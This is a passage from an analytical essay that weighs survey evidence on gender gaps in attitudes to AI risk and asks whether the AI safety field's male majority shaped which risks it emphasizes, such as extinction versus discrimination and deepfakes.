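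After the researchers accounted for all four values, men still expected more benefit from AI than women did and supported its use more. These values therefore do not explain the whole gender gap. They might explain some of it, but testing that would require comparing the gap with and without the values in the model. The survey took place before ChatGPT was released, when many respondents had no firm opinion about AI.

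The findings make it harder to apply the theory of identity-protective cognition to AI. Conservatives and people comfortable with hierarchy tend to see less environmental danger. But *Conservatism predicts aversion to consequential Artificial Intelligence* reports that more conservative people saw greater risk in AI for medical diagnosis and driverless cars, while men saw less risk than women in both. In 2021, AI may not yet have been clearly part of the political conflicts that shape views of pollution and guns. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues also did not test combinations of values, such as hierarchy with individualism, which the theory relies on.

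### Is there a white male effect for AI?

No study appears to have tested directly whether white men are unusually unconcerned about AI, which would require comparing the gender gap among white people with the gap among others. Several studies examine gender and race separately. In *Trust, Experience, and Innovation (2025)*, an American survey, women were consistently more negative about AI, while being white was unrelated to concern, support for development or expected effects. *What influences attitudes about artificial intelligence adoption* surveyed American local officials about nine uses of AI. Being female was a significant predictor for three of them, and being white for none.

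These results are indirect evidence against a strong white male effect. Suppose white men rated AI's danger at 4 and everyone else rated it at 5, in a population that was three-quarters white and half male. Men would average 4.25 and women 5, a gap of 0.75. White people would average 4.5 and people of other races 5, a gap of 0.5. A study that entered gender and race separately should find a racial gap about two-thirds as large as the gender gap. A small survey could miss the racial gap, but a strong white male effect should produce a consistent one across studies.

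Other studies suggest that race may even have the opposite effect. In *From tools to thieves (2025)*, which analyzes the metaphors people use for AI, nonwhite participants, especially Black participants, trusted AI more than white participants did and were more willing to adopt it. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety (2023)* examines gender and race together, but in judgments about whether particular chatbot conversations were safe. White and South Asian women reported more safety problems than men of the same group, while among other Asian raters women reported fewer. Noticing an unsafe reply is different from worrying about AI, so this is only weak evidence that the gender gap in concern varies between ethnic groups.

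### Familiarity

Lack of experience with AI does not seem to be the main reason women are more negative about it. In 2024 Pew Research Center found that 39% of American men and 28% of women had used a chatbot. By February 2026, 50% of men and 47% of women used one, and 44% of each sex used ChatGPT. The wording of the question had changed slightly, but this probably can't explain such a large narrowing. In the same 2026 survey, women were still 11 percentage points less likely than men to expect AI to have a positive effect on society.

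Whether someone uses chatbots at all can therefore explain very little of the current gap. Even if every user were optimistic and every nonuser were not, a 3-point difference in use would produce only a 3-point difference in optimism. How often people use chatbots could matter more, since 27% of men and 20% of women used them daily. If daily users were 40 points more likely than others to be optimistic, that 7-point difference would explain 0.07 × 40 = 2.8 points of the gap, or about a quarter. This probably overstates the effect of experience, because people who already like AI have more reason to use it every day.

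Women also seem to find chatbots less useful. In Pew's survey, 35% of men and 25% of women said that chatbots helped their productivity. If everyone who said this was a chatbot user, they made up about 70% of male users and 53% of female users. The difference may come from the work women and men do, how they use chatbots, or what they expect from them. Men were also more likely to have heard a lot about AI (55% against 41%) and to feel very or extremely confident using chatbots (22% against 15%).

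*Gender differences in artificial intelligence* (Russo, Romano and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that, among 335 adults, women reported more anxiety about AI and less knowledge and use of it. A survey taken at one time can't show whether unfamiliarity causes anxiety or anxiety keeps people from using AI. An experiment that gave randomly chosen people regular access to a chatbot would be more informative, because it could show whether women's views became closer to men's. In the meantime, people who work with AI every day offer a rough test, because a gap caused mainly by unfamiliarity should nearly disappear among them.

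## Comparing men and women within the field

Polls of the public are weak evidence about whether the AI safety community's sex ratio biased its views, because few of the women polled would ever join the field. Comparing women and men who already work on AI gives better evidence, since they have similar knowledge and chose similar careers. If they agree about AI's risks, the shortage of women probably had little effect on the community's views.

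The comparison can still miss some of the sex ratio's effect. Suppose 20 women join a field and 8 think it neglects discrimination. If 6 of those 8 give up and leave, only 2 of the remaining 14 women will hold that view (14%, down from 40%). The women who stayed might then agree with the men, even though the women who joined had different views.

Evidence is also scarcest for women who work on AI safety, the group most relevant to this comparison. Surveys of AI experts and effective altruists include hundreds of women, but many of them do not work on AI safety. AE Studio's survey of alignment researchers includes about a dozen women.

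### AI experts

The widest known gap is among AI experts in general. Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025) compares 5,410 American adults with 1,013 experts, who answered between August and October 2024. Pew drew the experts from a list of authors and presenters at 21 AI conferences, which covered subjects from technical research to business, policy and ethics. Participants had to live in the United States and confirm that their work involved AI or a related subject. Because nobody knows the makeup of the profession, Pew could not weight the answers to match it, and the results describe only the experts who responded.

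| View | Male experts | Female experts | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will have a positive effect on the United States over 20 years | 63% | 36% | 27 |
| More excited than concerned about AI in daily life | 53% | 30% | 23 |
| AI will benefit them personally | 81% | 64% | 17 |

Of all the experts, 56% expected a positive effect on the country, compared with 63% of the men and 36% of the women, so women must have been about a quarter of the sample, or roughly 260 people. The 27-point gap has a margin of error of about 7 points, so chance can't explain it.

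Among the public, 22% of men and 12% of women expected a positive effect, a gap of 10 points. This gap is smaller than the one among experts partly because so few members of the public were positive at all. In both groups, men were about 1.8 times as likely as women to give the positive answer. Men's odds of giving that answer (the share who gave it divided by the share who didn't) were 3.0 times women's among experts and 2.1 times women's among the public. By these measures, the gap among experts is at least about as large as the public's, though perhaps not nearly three times as large.

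Expertise seems to go with optimism about AI, since female experts were more positive than men in the general public (36% against 22%). But male experts were more positive than female experts, which counts against the idea that women are wary of AI mainly because they know less about it.

The female and male experts may have done different kinds of work, which could explain part of the gap. For example, half of the women but only a fifth of the men might have worked on ethics or policy. If 20% of people in those areas, regardless of sex, were positive about AI, compared with 65% of everyone else, then 42.5% of women and 56% of men would be positive, a gap half as large as the actual one. Some opinions do vary by workplace. About 60% of experts at universities had little or no confidence that American companies would develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those at private companies.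 Ruling out a difference in work as an explanation would require comparing women and men who do the same kind of work.

A gap in general outlook does not necessarily extend to particular dangers. Experts were about as likely as the public to be highly concerned about inaccurate information (70% against 66%) and biased decisions (55% each), but much less likely to be highly concerned about lost jobs (25% against 56%) and weaker connections between people (37% against 57%). Pew Research Center does not break down the expert figures by gender, so female experts might be more worried than male experts about every item, or they might only expect fewer benefits from AI.

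Women and men in the field disagree about whose views AI's designers consider. Three-quarters of experts thought designers took men's perspectives into account at least somewhat well, but only 44% thought so about women's. Pew Research Center's *Views of risks, opportunities and regulation of AI* also reports that female experts were far less likely than male experts to think designers accounted well for women's perspectives. Most respondents were men, so a group with equal numbers of men and women would have given a figure below 44%.

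Many insiders of both sexes therefore see a problem like the one the bias claim describes. In one of 30 follow-up interviews, a Black expert linked this problem to risk, arguing that the people most excited about AI are mainly men, while the least represented groups will be the first to lose work to AI. Still, the survey question was about people who design AI, most of whom do not work on safety, and a designer who overlooks what women want from a product can still notice its dangers.

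### Published AI researchers

No large survey of AI researchers appears to report women's and men's estimates of extinction risk separately. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) comes closest. It reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. It compares estimates of extinction risk by workplace, region and how much respondents had thought about the question, but not by gender. The median estimate was 10% among researchers who had studied in Asia as undergraduates and 5% among those from Europe or North America. It was 9% among people who had thought a lot about the question and 5% among those who had thought little about it.

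Grace and colleagues do report one difference between women and men. They asked respondents to imagine machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people, and to assign probabilities totaling 100% to five possible effects on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad" (for example, human extinction). Women generally expected less extreme outcomes than men, both good and bad.

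The paper does not give the size of this difference, which was probably based on a small number of women. To check whether respondents were typical, the researchers looked up the likely gender of 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. About one in ten of these people were women, and the share of women among respondents was only two-thirds of the share among non-respondents. If the comparison of opinions used the same 369 respondents, it included about 30 women.

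Even so, the result suggests how Pew's female experts could be less optimistic than the men without being more afraid of extinction. For example, a man might give a 20% chance to an extremely good outcome and 10% to an extremely bad one, such as extinction, while a woman gives them 10% and 5%. She is less optimistic than he is, but she also thinks the extremely bad outcome is half as likely. If women in AI safety differed from men in this way, the shortage of women would have raised the field's estimates of extinction risk, whereas the public's gender gap might suggest that it lowered them.

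O'Donovan and colleagues surveyed many more women, about 770, but did not report whether women named existential risk as their greatest worry more or less often than men. They tested whether some worries varied by gender, and reported that women were more likely to name bias. Women probably gave about 670 of the 3,718 written answers, enough that a gap of more than about 1.5 percentage points on existential risk would usually have been statistically significant. The researchers may have looked for a gap and found nothing worth reporting, but they do not say so.

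Among researchers who considered artificial general intelligence inevitable, 5% named existential risk or the difficulty of aligning AI as a concern, compared with 1% of those who did not. (The survey did not define artificial general intelligence, but the term usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks.) A fair comparison of how worried women and men are would therefore need to account for what kind of AI they expect.

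Almost everyone in the survey agreed that regulators should consider AI's impact on different groups, but women agreed significantly more strongly. O'Donovan and colleagues draw on feminist sociology to predict that researchers from marginalized groups will choose somewhat different priorities because of their position in society. Women's stronger agreement here and their greater worry about bias both fit that prediction.

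### Effective altruists

Effective altruists are closer to the AI safety community than AI researchers in general are, and their surveys measure priorities directly. *EA Survey: Cause Prioritization*, by Elsey and Moss, analyzes the 2022 round, in which about 3,000 people rated each cause from 1 (no resources) to 5 (top priority). It measures how much a person favored longtermist causes by averaging their ratings for AI risk, biosecurity, nuclear risk and two broader categories, then subtracting their average rating for near-term causes, mainly global poverty and mental health. Someone who averaged 4 on longtermist causes and 3 on near-term causes would score +1.

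Men and women might score differently because of age or experience, so Elsey and Moss used regression to account for such characteristics. In simplified form, their model was:

score = *a* + *b*₁ × (is a man) + *b*₂ × (is highly engaged) + *b*₃ × (age) + …

The remaining terms covered the year a person joined the movement, their ethnicity, whether they were a student and whether they lived in the United States. The coefficient *b*₁ is the difference between men and everyone else, including non-binary people, among respondents who match on all the other terms.

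Men favored longtermist over near-term causes more than other respondents did, but not necessarily because they cared more about AI. Elsey and Moss highlight men's lower ratings for global poverty, mental health and animal welfare, and don't mention a higher rating for AI risk. For example, if a man rated AI risk 4 and poverty 3, while a woman rated both 4, he would favor the longtermist cause by one point and she would favor neither, even though they rated AI risk the same.

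People's priorities were generally most strongly associated with how engaged they were in the movement. Among highly engaged respondents, 47% gave their top rating only to a longtermist cause and 13% only to a near-term one. Among less engaged respondents, the figures were 26% and 31%. People may come to favor longtermist causes as they spend time in the movement, or people who dislike those causes may never become very involved.

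Holding engagement constant could also hide part of the gender gap. If some women are less engaged because they think the movement neglects poverty, comparing them only with equally engaged men removes one effect of that disagreement. A model that left out engagement would include that effect, but it would also include any gap that arose because women had less time or felt unwelcome.

Men and women also differed over principles. Men were more likely to agree with being "roughly risk-neutral", which means judging a gamble only by its average result. A risk-neutral donor would value a 1% chance of saving 10,000 lives as much as saving 100 lives for certain. Men were also more comfortable supporting projects that were unlikely to succeed but could have a large impact, and more likely to think that effects on the very long-term future matter most. All three views were correlated with support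 for longtermist causes.

None of these views was a consensus among respondents. Only 37% of all respondents agreed with risk neutrality, while 41% disagreed, so many men must have rejected it too. Opinion about the long-term future was also fairly evenly divided (46% to 37%), but support for low-probability projects was much more common (66% to 19%).

Women in the movement do not seem to dislike speculative ideas in general. Men were less likely than other respondents to think there was more than a 10% chance that ants can have experiences such as pain, a belief that most people outside the movement would probably find strange. Men were also less likely to say they had learned a lot from effective altruists with different priorities. This is slight evidence that men might be slower to see the merits of other people's causes, although it relies on respondents' own accounts of what they learned.

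By 2024, the gender gap on longtermist causes looked weaker. About 1,850 people rated the causes that year, and many of them also said how they would divide the movement's resources among longtermist causes, near-term causes that help humans, near-term causes that help animals, and everything else. After accounting for respondents' other characteristics, men allocated only marginally more to longtermist causes than other respondents did. The clear gender differences were on climate change and mental health, which women and non-binary people rated as higher priorities than men did.

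Allocations differed far more by engagement than by gender. Highly engaged people gave 38.9% of resources to longtermist causes, compared with 29.7% for less engaged people. They gave 29.6% to near-term human causes, compared with 45.8% for less engaged people.

The measures changed between the two surveys, so the results don't establish that men's and women's priorities converged. The 2022 score combined two gaps, so if men rated longtermist causes 0.2 points higher than women and near-term causes 0.2 points lower, men's and women's scores would differ by 0.4. The 2024 measure, the share that people give to longtermist causes, captures only one side of that disagreement. The 2024 sample was also smaller, which made modest gaps harder to detect, and the final analysis dropped country of residence because a few countries had distorted the results.

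The longtermist category is a reasonable but imperfect guide to how much of the movement's effort a person wants to spend on AI and similar dangers. People who gave AI risk high ratings put almost twice as large a share of resources into longtermist causes as people who gave it low ratings. However, someone who expects an AI catastrophe within ten years might consider it a near-term problem.

Another community survey asked effective altruists about their concerns with the movement. Women and non-binary people were more likely than men to mention diversity and inclusion, as well as the movement's choice of causes, including an excessive focus on AI, existential risk and the long-term future. Men more often mentioned scandals, leadership and the quality of the movement's reasoning. These answers are more direct evidence of a disagreement about AI than the ratings are, but the disagreement is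 about how much the movement should prioritize AI, and a person who believes AI might kill everyone can still think the movement spends too little on other causes, such as malaria.

### Alignment researchers

AE Studio found that female alignment researchers were slightly less likely than male ones to see alignment as fundamentally about controlling AI rather than coexisting with it. The women were also more likely to want the field to draw on many disciplines, and slightly less likely to think that alignment researchers need a background in computer science, mathematics, physics, engineering or a similar field.

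All of these results rest on about a dozen women. With 12 women, one person changing her answer moves the group's result by about 8 percentage points. If about half of the 12 women and half of the roughly 113 men agreed with a statement, the margin of error on the gender gap would be roughly 30 points. Respondents answered on a five-point scale from strong disagreement to strong agreement, and if their answers had a standard deviation of about 1.1, chance alone could easily produce an average gap of 0.6 points. AE Studio does not give a statistical test for any of the three differences, and calls two of them slight.

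The project was also exploratory. AE Studio asked about many subjects and then picked out results that seemed interesting, which will usually turn up a few gaps even if women and men agree. AE Studio's conclusion that female researchers have "meaningfully different views" on basic questions about alignment is therefore too strong. At most, the survey suggests questions worth asking a few hundred women.

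Even if the differences are real, they are not about how dangerous AI is. A researcher who hopes for coexistence may fear extinction as much as a colleague who wants control. More than 55% of all the alignment researchers wanted a more multidisciplinary field, so the women who held this view agreed with the majority of a mostly male group.

In the same survey, AE Studio measured people's general willingness to take risks with the General Risk Propensity Scale. Most alignment researchers and effective altruists scored near the middle, leaning slightly toward caution, and fewer than 15% of either group reached 4 out of 5. These scores give little support to the idea that the field is full of reckless men. Both groups were also more sensitive to negative emotions than the general population. AE Studio suggests that this sensitivity and an aversion to risk may attract people to the field, but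 may also discourage them from bold research.

These scores are compatible with men's greater support for risk neutrality in the EA Survey, because a person's temperament can differ from their principles about charity. Someone who buys travel insurance and avoids motorcycles might still want a large foundation to fund long shots, because it can support hundreds of them and needs only a few to succeed.

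AE Studio reports the risk-taking scores for each group as a whole, so they don't show whether women in the field are more cautious than men. The data are public, and the sample of effective altruists includes roughly 80 women, enough that comparing them with the men could reveal a gap of about a quarter of a standard deviation or more. The dozen female alignment researchers are too few for that comparison.

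Applicants to the MATS research fellowship provide a larger sample of women who want to work on AI safety. In the summer 2024 and winter 2024–25 rounds, 719 applicants gave their gender and marked the research areas that interested them. About 180 of them were women, judging by women's share of applicants in those rounds. Interest leaned most toward men in mechanistic interpretability, which studies how the internal parts of a model produce its behavior, and most toward women in AI governance, the study of the laws and institutions that could make AI safer. Women were also relatively more interested in cooperative AI, which studies how AI systems can work well with people and each other.

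The interest in cooperative AI seems to match the preference for coexistence in AE Studio's survey. Both results are weak, but together they are better evidence than either alone, especially since they come from different questions. The best test for a bias in remedies would compare men and women who agree that the risks are serious. The applicants come closer to this than any other group, because people who apply to an AI safety fellowship presumably do agree.

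However, the applicants' training could explain much of the pattern. Software engineering and physics, which prepare people for interpretability research, are mostly male, while women are about 60% of people in the humanities, which lead more often to governance. An interest in governance also doesn't imply less fear of extinction, since the leaders at the 2026 summit favored policy work too. Comparing women and men with the same degree would show whether women prefer different remedies or have mostly trained for different work.

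## Whether the sex ratio shaped which risks were emphasized

Critics are right that AI safety research rarely deals with discrimination, sexual deepfakes or other harms that AI already causes, but there is little evidence that the shortage of women is the reason. Most other AI researchers are also men, yet as a group they publish a good deal about discrimination and privacy and seldom name extinction as their main worry.

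### Privilege and distant dangers

Kate Crawford, a researcher at Microsoft, made the best-known version of the charge in a 2016 New York Times essay, *Artificial Intelligence’s White Guy Problem*. Elon Musk, Nick Bostrom and others were warning that machines smarter than people could threaten humanity. Crawford called this worry "a distraction from the very real problems with artificial intelligence today", such as sexism and racism in software that sorts and judges people. She wrote that the loudest voices in the debate were affluent white men, for whom the biggest threat was perhaps "the rise of an artificially intelligent apex predator", while for people who already faced bias, "the threats are here."

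One of Crawford's examples in the New York Times was software that predicts whether criminal defendants will reoffend. The news organization ProPublica had found that the software wrongly flagged black defendants as high-risk at twice the rate of white defendants. People who never expect to stand trial could easily overlook a problem like this without any ill will.

Other critics have made similar arguments. In Rolling Stone India's *These Women Tried to Warn Us About AI* (2023), Rumman Chowdhury, who once led an ethics team at Twitter, says that people who fear extinction are usually wealthy, white or male enough to escape structural inequality, and so look elsewhere for the world's biggest problems. In an interview with Fast Company, Meredith Whittaker, president of the Signal Foundation, criticized Geoffrey Hinton's warnings about AI. *Meredith Whittaker on AI doomerism* quotes her objection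 to waiting until "the people who are most privileged now" are in danger before treating a risk as big enough to matter.

The best evidence for the argument comes from facial recognition. As a student, Joy Buolamwini found that face-detection software often missed her dark-skinned face but recognized her when she put on a white Halloween mask. She and Timnit Gebru later published tests in which such systems misclassified up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women but only 0.8% of white men. A researcher whose face the software recognized would have had less reason to look for the problem. But this case involves race as much as sex, and there is no equally clear example from AI safety of a danger that women noticed and similarly trained men missed.

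It is harder to show that being spared present-day harms makes people worry about extinction. If it did, the worry should be common among men who work on AI. But most of the AI researchers in O'Donovan and colleagues' survey were men, and few of the researchers named an existential risk as their greatest concern. Among the general public, women and men are about equally worried that AI will end the human race.

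The public worries about existential risk from AI but gives it lower priority than the AI safety field does. In a 2025 poll by the research group Seismic, existential risk ranked last among AI concerns in every demographic group, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*. This supports the critics' view that the field's priorities are unusual. But the men polled also ranked existential risk last, so being male isn't enough to make someone rank it first.

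Privilege also seems to be a poor guide to whether someone will be optimistic or fearful about technology, because it has been used to explain both. In a 2017 essay summarized in e-flux's *Know Thy Futurist*, the mathematician Cathy O'Neil observed that technology's optimists tend to be rich, male and white, while its pessimists tend to come from marginalized groups. Crawford had used much the same background to explain why some people fear superintelligence.

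*Defense against discourse* recounts a complaint by Scott Alexander, a blogger popular with rationalists, that O'Neil wanted to tell readers what to think about the future but never made "a real argument for it". This is a good objection to dismissing a danger because of who believes in it, but the makeup of the field could still partly explain why it studied that danger instead of another.

Hinton, a pioneer of the technology behind today's AI, replied more directly to the charge of distraction. He told Rolling Stone that people need to confront bias and discrimination urgently, but that machines replacing humanity would be a more serious threat. Anyone who thinks extinction is reasonably likely can accept this ranking, whatever their own experience of discrimination. The disagreement is then mostly about the probability of extinction, which critics such as Crawford and Chowdhury seem to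 consider very low.

Gebru and Torres, in *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), blame ideology more than experience. They trace the drive to build artificial general intelligence to the twentieth-century eugenics movement, and argue that its discriminatory attitudes, including sexism, remain widespread among the people building AI. They say these people use the language of "safety" to evade accountability. If this account is right, sexism might both keep women out of the field and make harms to women seem unimportant. The field's priorities and its sex ratio would then have a common cause, and recruiting women who held the same ideology would do little to change those priorities.

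Gebru and Torres's argument is weaker when applied to people who want to stop the development of artificial general intelligence. Gebru and Torres recommend that researchers work on well-defined tasks instead of trying to build an all-knowing system, and campaigners against superintelligence could agree with that while rejecting nearly everything else in the paper. The argument is also limited because a belief's history doesn't show whether the belief is true.

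### The comparison with AI ethics

Some accounts present the dispute as women against men. Rolling Stone India contrasts Gebru, Buolamwini, Chowdhury and other women who warned about discrimination with the powerful men who warned about extinction in 2023. Gebru lost her job at Google in 2020 after a disagreement over a paper on the harms of language models, though Google says she resigned. Hinton, also at Google, made the front page of the New York Times when he spoke out three years later. The contrast is some evidence about whose warnings got attention, but it doesn't show that gender determined what each person feared.

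Women have also led work on extinction risk. Katja Grace is the lead researcher at AI Impacts, which ran the largest survey of AI researchers' views on the subject. Holly Elmore founded the American branch of PauseAI, which campaigns to halt development of the most powerful systems. Concern about extinction is therefore not limited to men, although women are a small minority of alignment researchers.

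Some of the best-known objections to Grace's survey came from men. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of a leading association of AI researchers, objects that many of the survey's questions assume the perspective of people who expect a catastrophe. Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher who took part and later regretted it, argues that vague talk of extinction draws attention away from more urgent problems. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist, complains that the survey left out the main conferences on AI ethics. Grace replied that researchers' views on extinction deserve at least one survey, without displacing other concerns.

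AI safety and AI ethics researchers also differ in training and politics. Roytburg and Miller say that safety researchers treat alignment as a problem of control, while ethicists treat it as a problem of justice. Safety researchers tend to ask how to make a system pursue its intended goal, and ethicists ask whose interests that goal serves. Some engineers object that calls for justice or inclusion are too vague to build into a model. People of either sex could learn these approaches through their education.

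In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) used language models to classify 69,290 papers accepted at ten AI conferences between 2020 and 2025. About 78% of the AI ethics papers mentioned harm to people or social groups in their abstracts, compared with 11% of the AI safety papers. One sentence about such harm was enough to count, but general references to catastrophic risk or harmful content were not.

However, about two-thirds of the 4,226 ethics papers, or roughly 2,780, appeared at general conferences on machine learning and language processing, where men predominate. The same conferences published about 2,120 safety papers. *Computer Science Communities* (2021) reports that women make up between 10% and 20% of authors in AI and machine learning. A mostly male research community therefore published more about ethics than about safety. Women may have written a disproportionate share of the ethics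 papers, but such a small minority is unlikely to have written most of them.

The sex ratio also poorly explains how quickly priorities changed. In Silva's data, safety grew from 0.5% of papers in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025, with the sharpest rise after 2023. The share of women in AI research can't have changed nearly as fast. The arrival of powerful chatbots and the money that followed are more plausible causes.

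These numbers only partly support the argument that safety research distracts from present-day harms. Ethics papers nearly quadrupled, from 318 to 1,213 a year, and their share of all papers stayed between 5% and 7%. But at the general conferences, the share of ethics papers fell to 4.2% in 2025, while the share of safety papers reached 6.4%. Safety may have drawn some attention away from ethics at those conferences.

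Open hostility between AI safety and AI ethics is rare in research papers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh classified 95.4% of 3,536 papers as disengaged from the tensions between the two fields, and only 32 as attempts to discredit the other side. Such attempts were more common among ethics papers, while attempts to connect the two fields' problems were more common among safety papers. This pattern is consistent with safety researchers leaving discrimination to ethics researchers.

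### Risk neutrality and enormous harms

A subtler argument concerns attitudes to risk. Among effective altruists, men are more likely than others to accept risk neutrality. Someone with little risk aversion could be relaxed about AI in general but still prioritize extinction, because a tiny chance of an enormous harm can outweigh a smaller, certain harm.

Suppose Ben is risk-neutral and Ana is risk-averse, and they agree about all the facts. Ben weights each result by its probability. Ana gives less weight to good results that might not happen. She starts with the value of the worse of two results, then adds *p*² times the difference between them, where *p* is the chance of the better one.

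They first consider whether to welcome AI. It has a 50% chance of making society better off by 100 units and a 50% chance of making it worse off by 40.

- Ben values AI at 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 40 = 30, so he welcomes it.
- Ana values it at −40 + 0.5² × 140 = −5, so she does not.

They then choose between two projects. One will certainly save 1,000 lives, perhaps by preventing an existing harm. The other has a one-in-a-million chance of preventing the extinction of 8 billion people.

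- Ben values the extinction project at 0.000001 × 8 billion = 8,000 lives, so he chooses it.
- Ana values it at 0.000001² × 8 billion = 0.008 lives, so she chooses the certain project.

Ben is less worried about AI than Ana but more willing to work on extinction. If men are more often like Ben, a mostly male field could neglect present-day harms even though men in general are more optimistic about AI.

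But the result depends on what Ana is cautious about. Here, she wants to be confident that her own project will achieve something. If she were cautious about humanity's future instead, she would apply her rule to the number of people who survive. If the extinction project raised humanity's chance of survival from 90% to 90.0001%, she would value it at (0.900001² − 0.9²) × 8 billion, or about 14,400 lives. She would support it even more strongly than Ben does, for much the same reason that cautious people buy insurance.

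The argument therefore holds only if women are more averse than men to the chance that their own efforts will fail. The EA Survey offers some support, since men were also more comfortable with efforts that were unlikely to succeed. But nobody appears to have tested whether this hypothesis explains priorities in AI safety.

Researchers could test whether risk neutrality explains why men favor work on extinction more than women do by surveying the same people about their attitude to risk and their priorities. Risk neutrality would not explain the gap if men still favored this work by the same margin when compared with women who had the same attitude to risk. The hypothesis would also fail if women and men in AI safety were equally willing to back long shots, or if the more cautious members gave extinction as much priority as everyone else.

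There are some reasons to doubt that the sex ratio shaped which risks were emphasized. Alignment researchers lean slightly toward caution about taking risks in general. Leaders in the field gave a median estimate of 25% for the chance of an AI catastrophe, which is high enough to worry a cautious person who believed it. But the chance that any one researcher prevents the disaster may still be tiny, so attitudes to long shots could affect who chooses this work.

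### Neglected harms and remedies

Sexual deepfakes are a good test of whether the field neglects harms to women, since most of the victims are women. Transformer lists women humiliated by deepfakes among the people most affected by AI and least represented in the safety community. It also suggests that the field may have few women partly because it gives near-term problems low priority. In that case, the field's priorities would have shaped its sex ratio, as well as the reverse.

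Research agendas give some support to the charge of neglect. Silva divided safety research into 19 topics, adapted from agendas published in 2025 by Anthropic's alignment team and others. The topics include deception by AI systems, biological risk and AI welfare, but not sexual deepfakes or harassment. One topic, evaluations of harm and trustworthiness, covers biased and unfair outputs and accounts for 91 of the 2,182 safety papers.

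Silva's 20 ethics topics don't include sexual deepfakes as a separate subject either. Papers about them could fall under privacy, consent or representational harm, so we can't count them from the lists. The lists also don't show that deepfakes are a standard topic in ethics that only safety researchers overlook.

The low number of safety papers that mention harm to people partly results from Silva's definitions. Silva counted a paper as safety research if it dealt with aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems, and usually classified work on social bias as ethics. Only 8 safety papers mentioned race, but a paper mainly about racial bias would normally have been classified as ethics. Silva acknowledges this problem and argues that the narrow definition matters because AI companies use it when they decide which risks require action.

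The companies' published safety frameworks are narrow. According to Silva, they concentrate on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and loss of control. Most set no level of discrimination that would require a company to act, though NVIDIA's and Cohere's do cover discriminatory outcomes. Leaving a harm out of a framework suggests that the company considers it less urgent, but the company can still address it under its ordinary rules, for example by forbidding users to make sexual deepfakes.

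The 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, which Silva also cites, covers a broader range of risks. It groups them into malicious use, malfunctions and effects on society as a whole, and sexual deepfakes would fit under malicious use. The field's narrowest documents therefore don't represent the full range of what the field considers a risk.

These omissions may have a cause that doesn't depend on who works in the field. *The Gender Code* (2025), a review of global AI governance documents, notes that many of them take a risk-based approach, which tends to focus on separate, measurable harms. Humiliation and gradual exclusion are hard to measure, so such documents may leave them out.

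Funding is another possible cause. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* describes how the FTX Future Fund, which the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried financed, strengthened effective altruist and longtermist organizations in 2022, before FTX went bankrupt. Both female and male researchers who wanted a job or a grant had a reason to adopt their funders' priorities. There appears to be no breakdown of AI safety grants in 2025 or 2026 that would show how much went to deepfakes or discrimination.

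Neglect is more troubling when safety measures themselves cause harm. Silva found papers showing that filters for toxic language, and the training that aligns models, can disadvantage speakers of African American English, but the papers presented this work as ethics instead of safety. Rolling Stone India recounts that Gebru and her coauthors had noticed a similar problem, in which companies that filtered their training data also removed words that gay and transgender people use about themselves. Dividing the work between two fields is a weak excuse for this neglect, because safety researchers should want to know when their own tools hurt people.

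Extinction research is surprisingly rare among Silva's safety papers. Control, deception, dangerous capabilities and biological risk together account for only 28 of them, or 1.3%. Most of the papers are about interpreting models, attacking them to find weaknesses, or training them to behave. Much of this work may be intended to prevent a catastrophe eventually, and safety researchers often publish outside conferences. Even so, critics' picture of a field that studies little except extinction fits its public warnings better than its published research.

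Neglect of particular remedies is easier to document. About 1% of the safety papers used evidence from human participants, compared with 10% of the ethics papers, and 0.4% included an audit of a system, compared with 5%. Only 21 safety papers were mainly about policy and governance. But 97% of the safety papers appeared at technical conferences, which attract technical work, so the authors' training is at least as good an explanation as their sex.

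Public campaigning is another remedy that the field neglected. Transformer reports that for years AI safety advocates preferred closed-door meetings with executives and policymakers, partly because they feared that publicity would start a race to build superintelligence. When 17 prominent safety experts discussed the community's mistakes, their main complaints were that it was too theoretical and too insular. Some insiders still defend a narrow approach. The commentator Anton Leicht argues that a popular movement trying to address everyone's concerns would end up neglecting extinction risk. A mostly male network may have made the insularity worse, but the strategic reasons for avoiding publicity and keeping a narrow focus could persuade women too.

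### Does a mostly male field understate danger?

The white male effect suggests that a field made up mostly of white men would underestimate AI's risks, including extinction, which is the opposite of Crawford's complaint.

Some powerful men in AI do seem untroubled by the prospect. Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024) reports that Google's cofounder Larry Page has dismissed efforts to prevent extinction by AI as "sentimental nonsense." Richard Sutton, a pioneer of machine learning, has said that AI could displace humanity and that "we should not resist succession." Sutton does not deny the danger but is unusually willing to accept it, so his view is not really an example of the white male effect.

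Page and Sutton also helped build AI and are not part of the safety community, whose leaders give high odds of catastrophe. Some of its members campaign to slow or stop AI. In March 2026 protesters gathered outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco to demand a halt to the race between AI companies. Transformer estimates that between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people came, and describes them as mostly men and nearly all white. These men took the danger of AI seriously despite the general tendency among white men to play down danger.

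The field may still show part of the effect despite its high estimates. The white men who rated older hazards lowest also had unusually high trust in experts and engineers. People in AI safety could likewise believe that AI is very dangerous but be too confident that they can control it. Transformer describes an early belief in the field that a small group of very smart people could save the world without the public's help or permission. Daniel Filan, a safety researcher, has compared the leading AI companies to oil companies founded by people who were deeply worried about climate change, and suggested that people should be suspicious of such a situation.

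This kind of overconfidence would be a more serious consequence of the sex ratio than a low estimate of risk, because it could lead people in the field to help build the systems they fear. But there is no direct evidence that men in AI safety are more confident than women. Researchers could survey women and men who give similar odds of extinction about how much they trust AI companies, governments and their own colleagues to prevent it.

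### Do male messengers put women off?

The sex ratio could also affect how the public responds to the field's warnings. A reader of one of Rethink Priorities' surveys suggested that people decide whether to worry about AI partly by asking whether people like them are worried. If most people giving warnings are white men with technical interests, other groups may conclude that the problem is not theirs.

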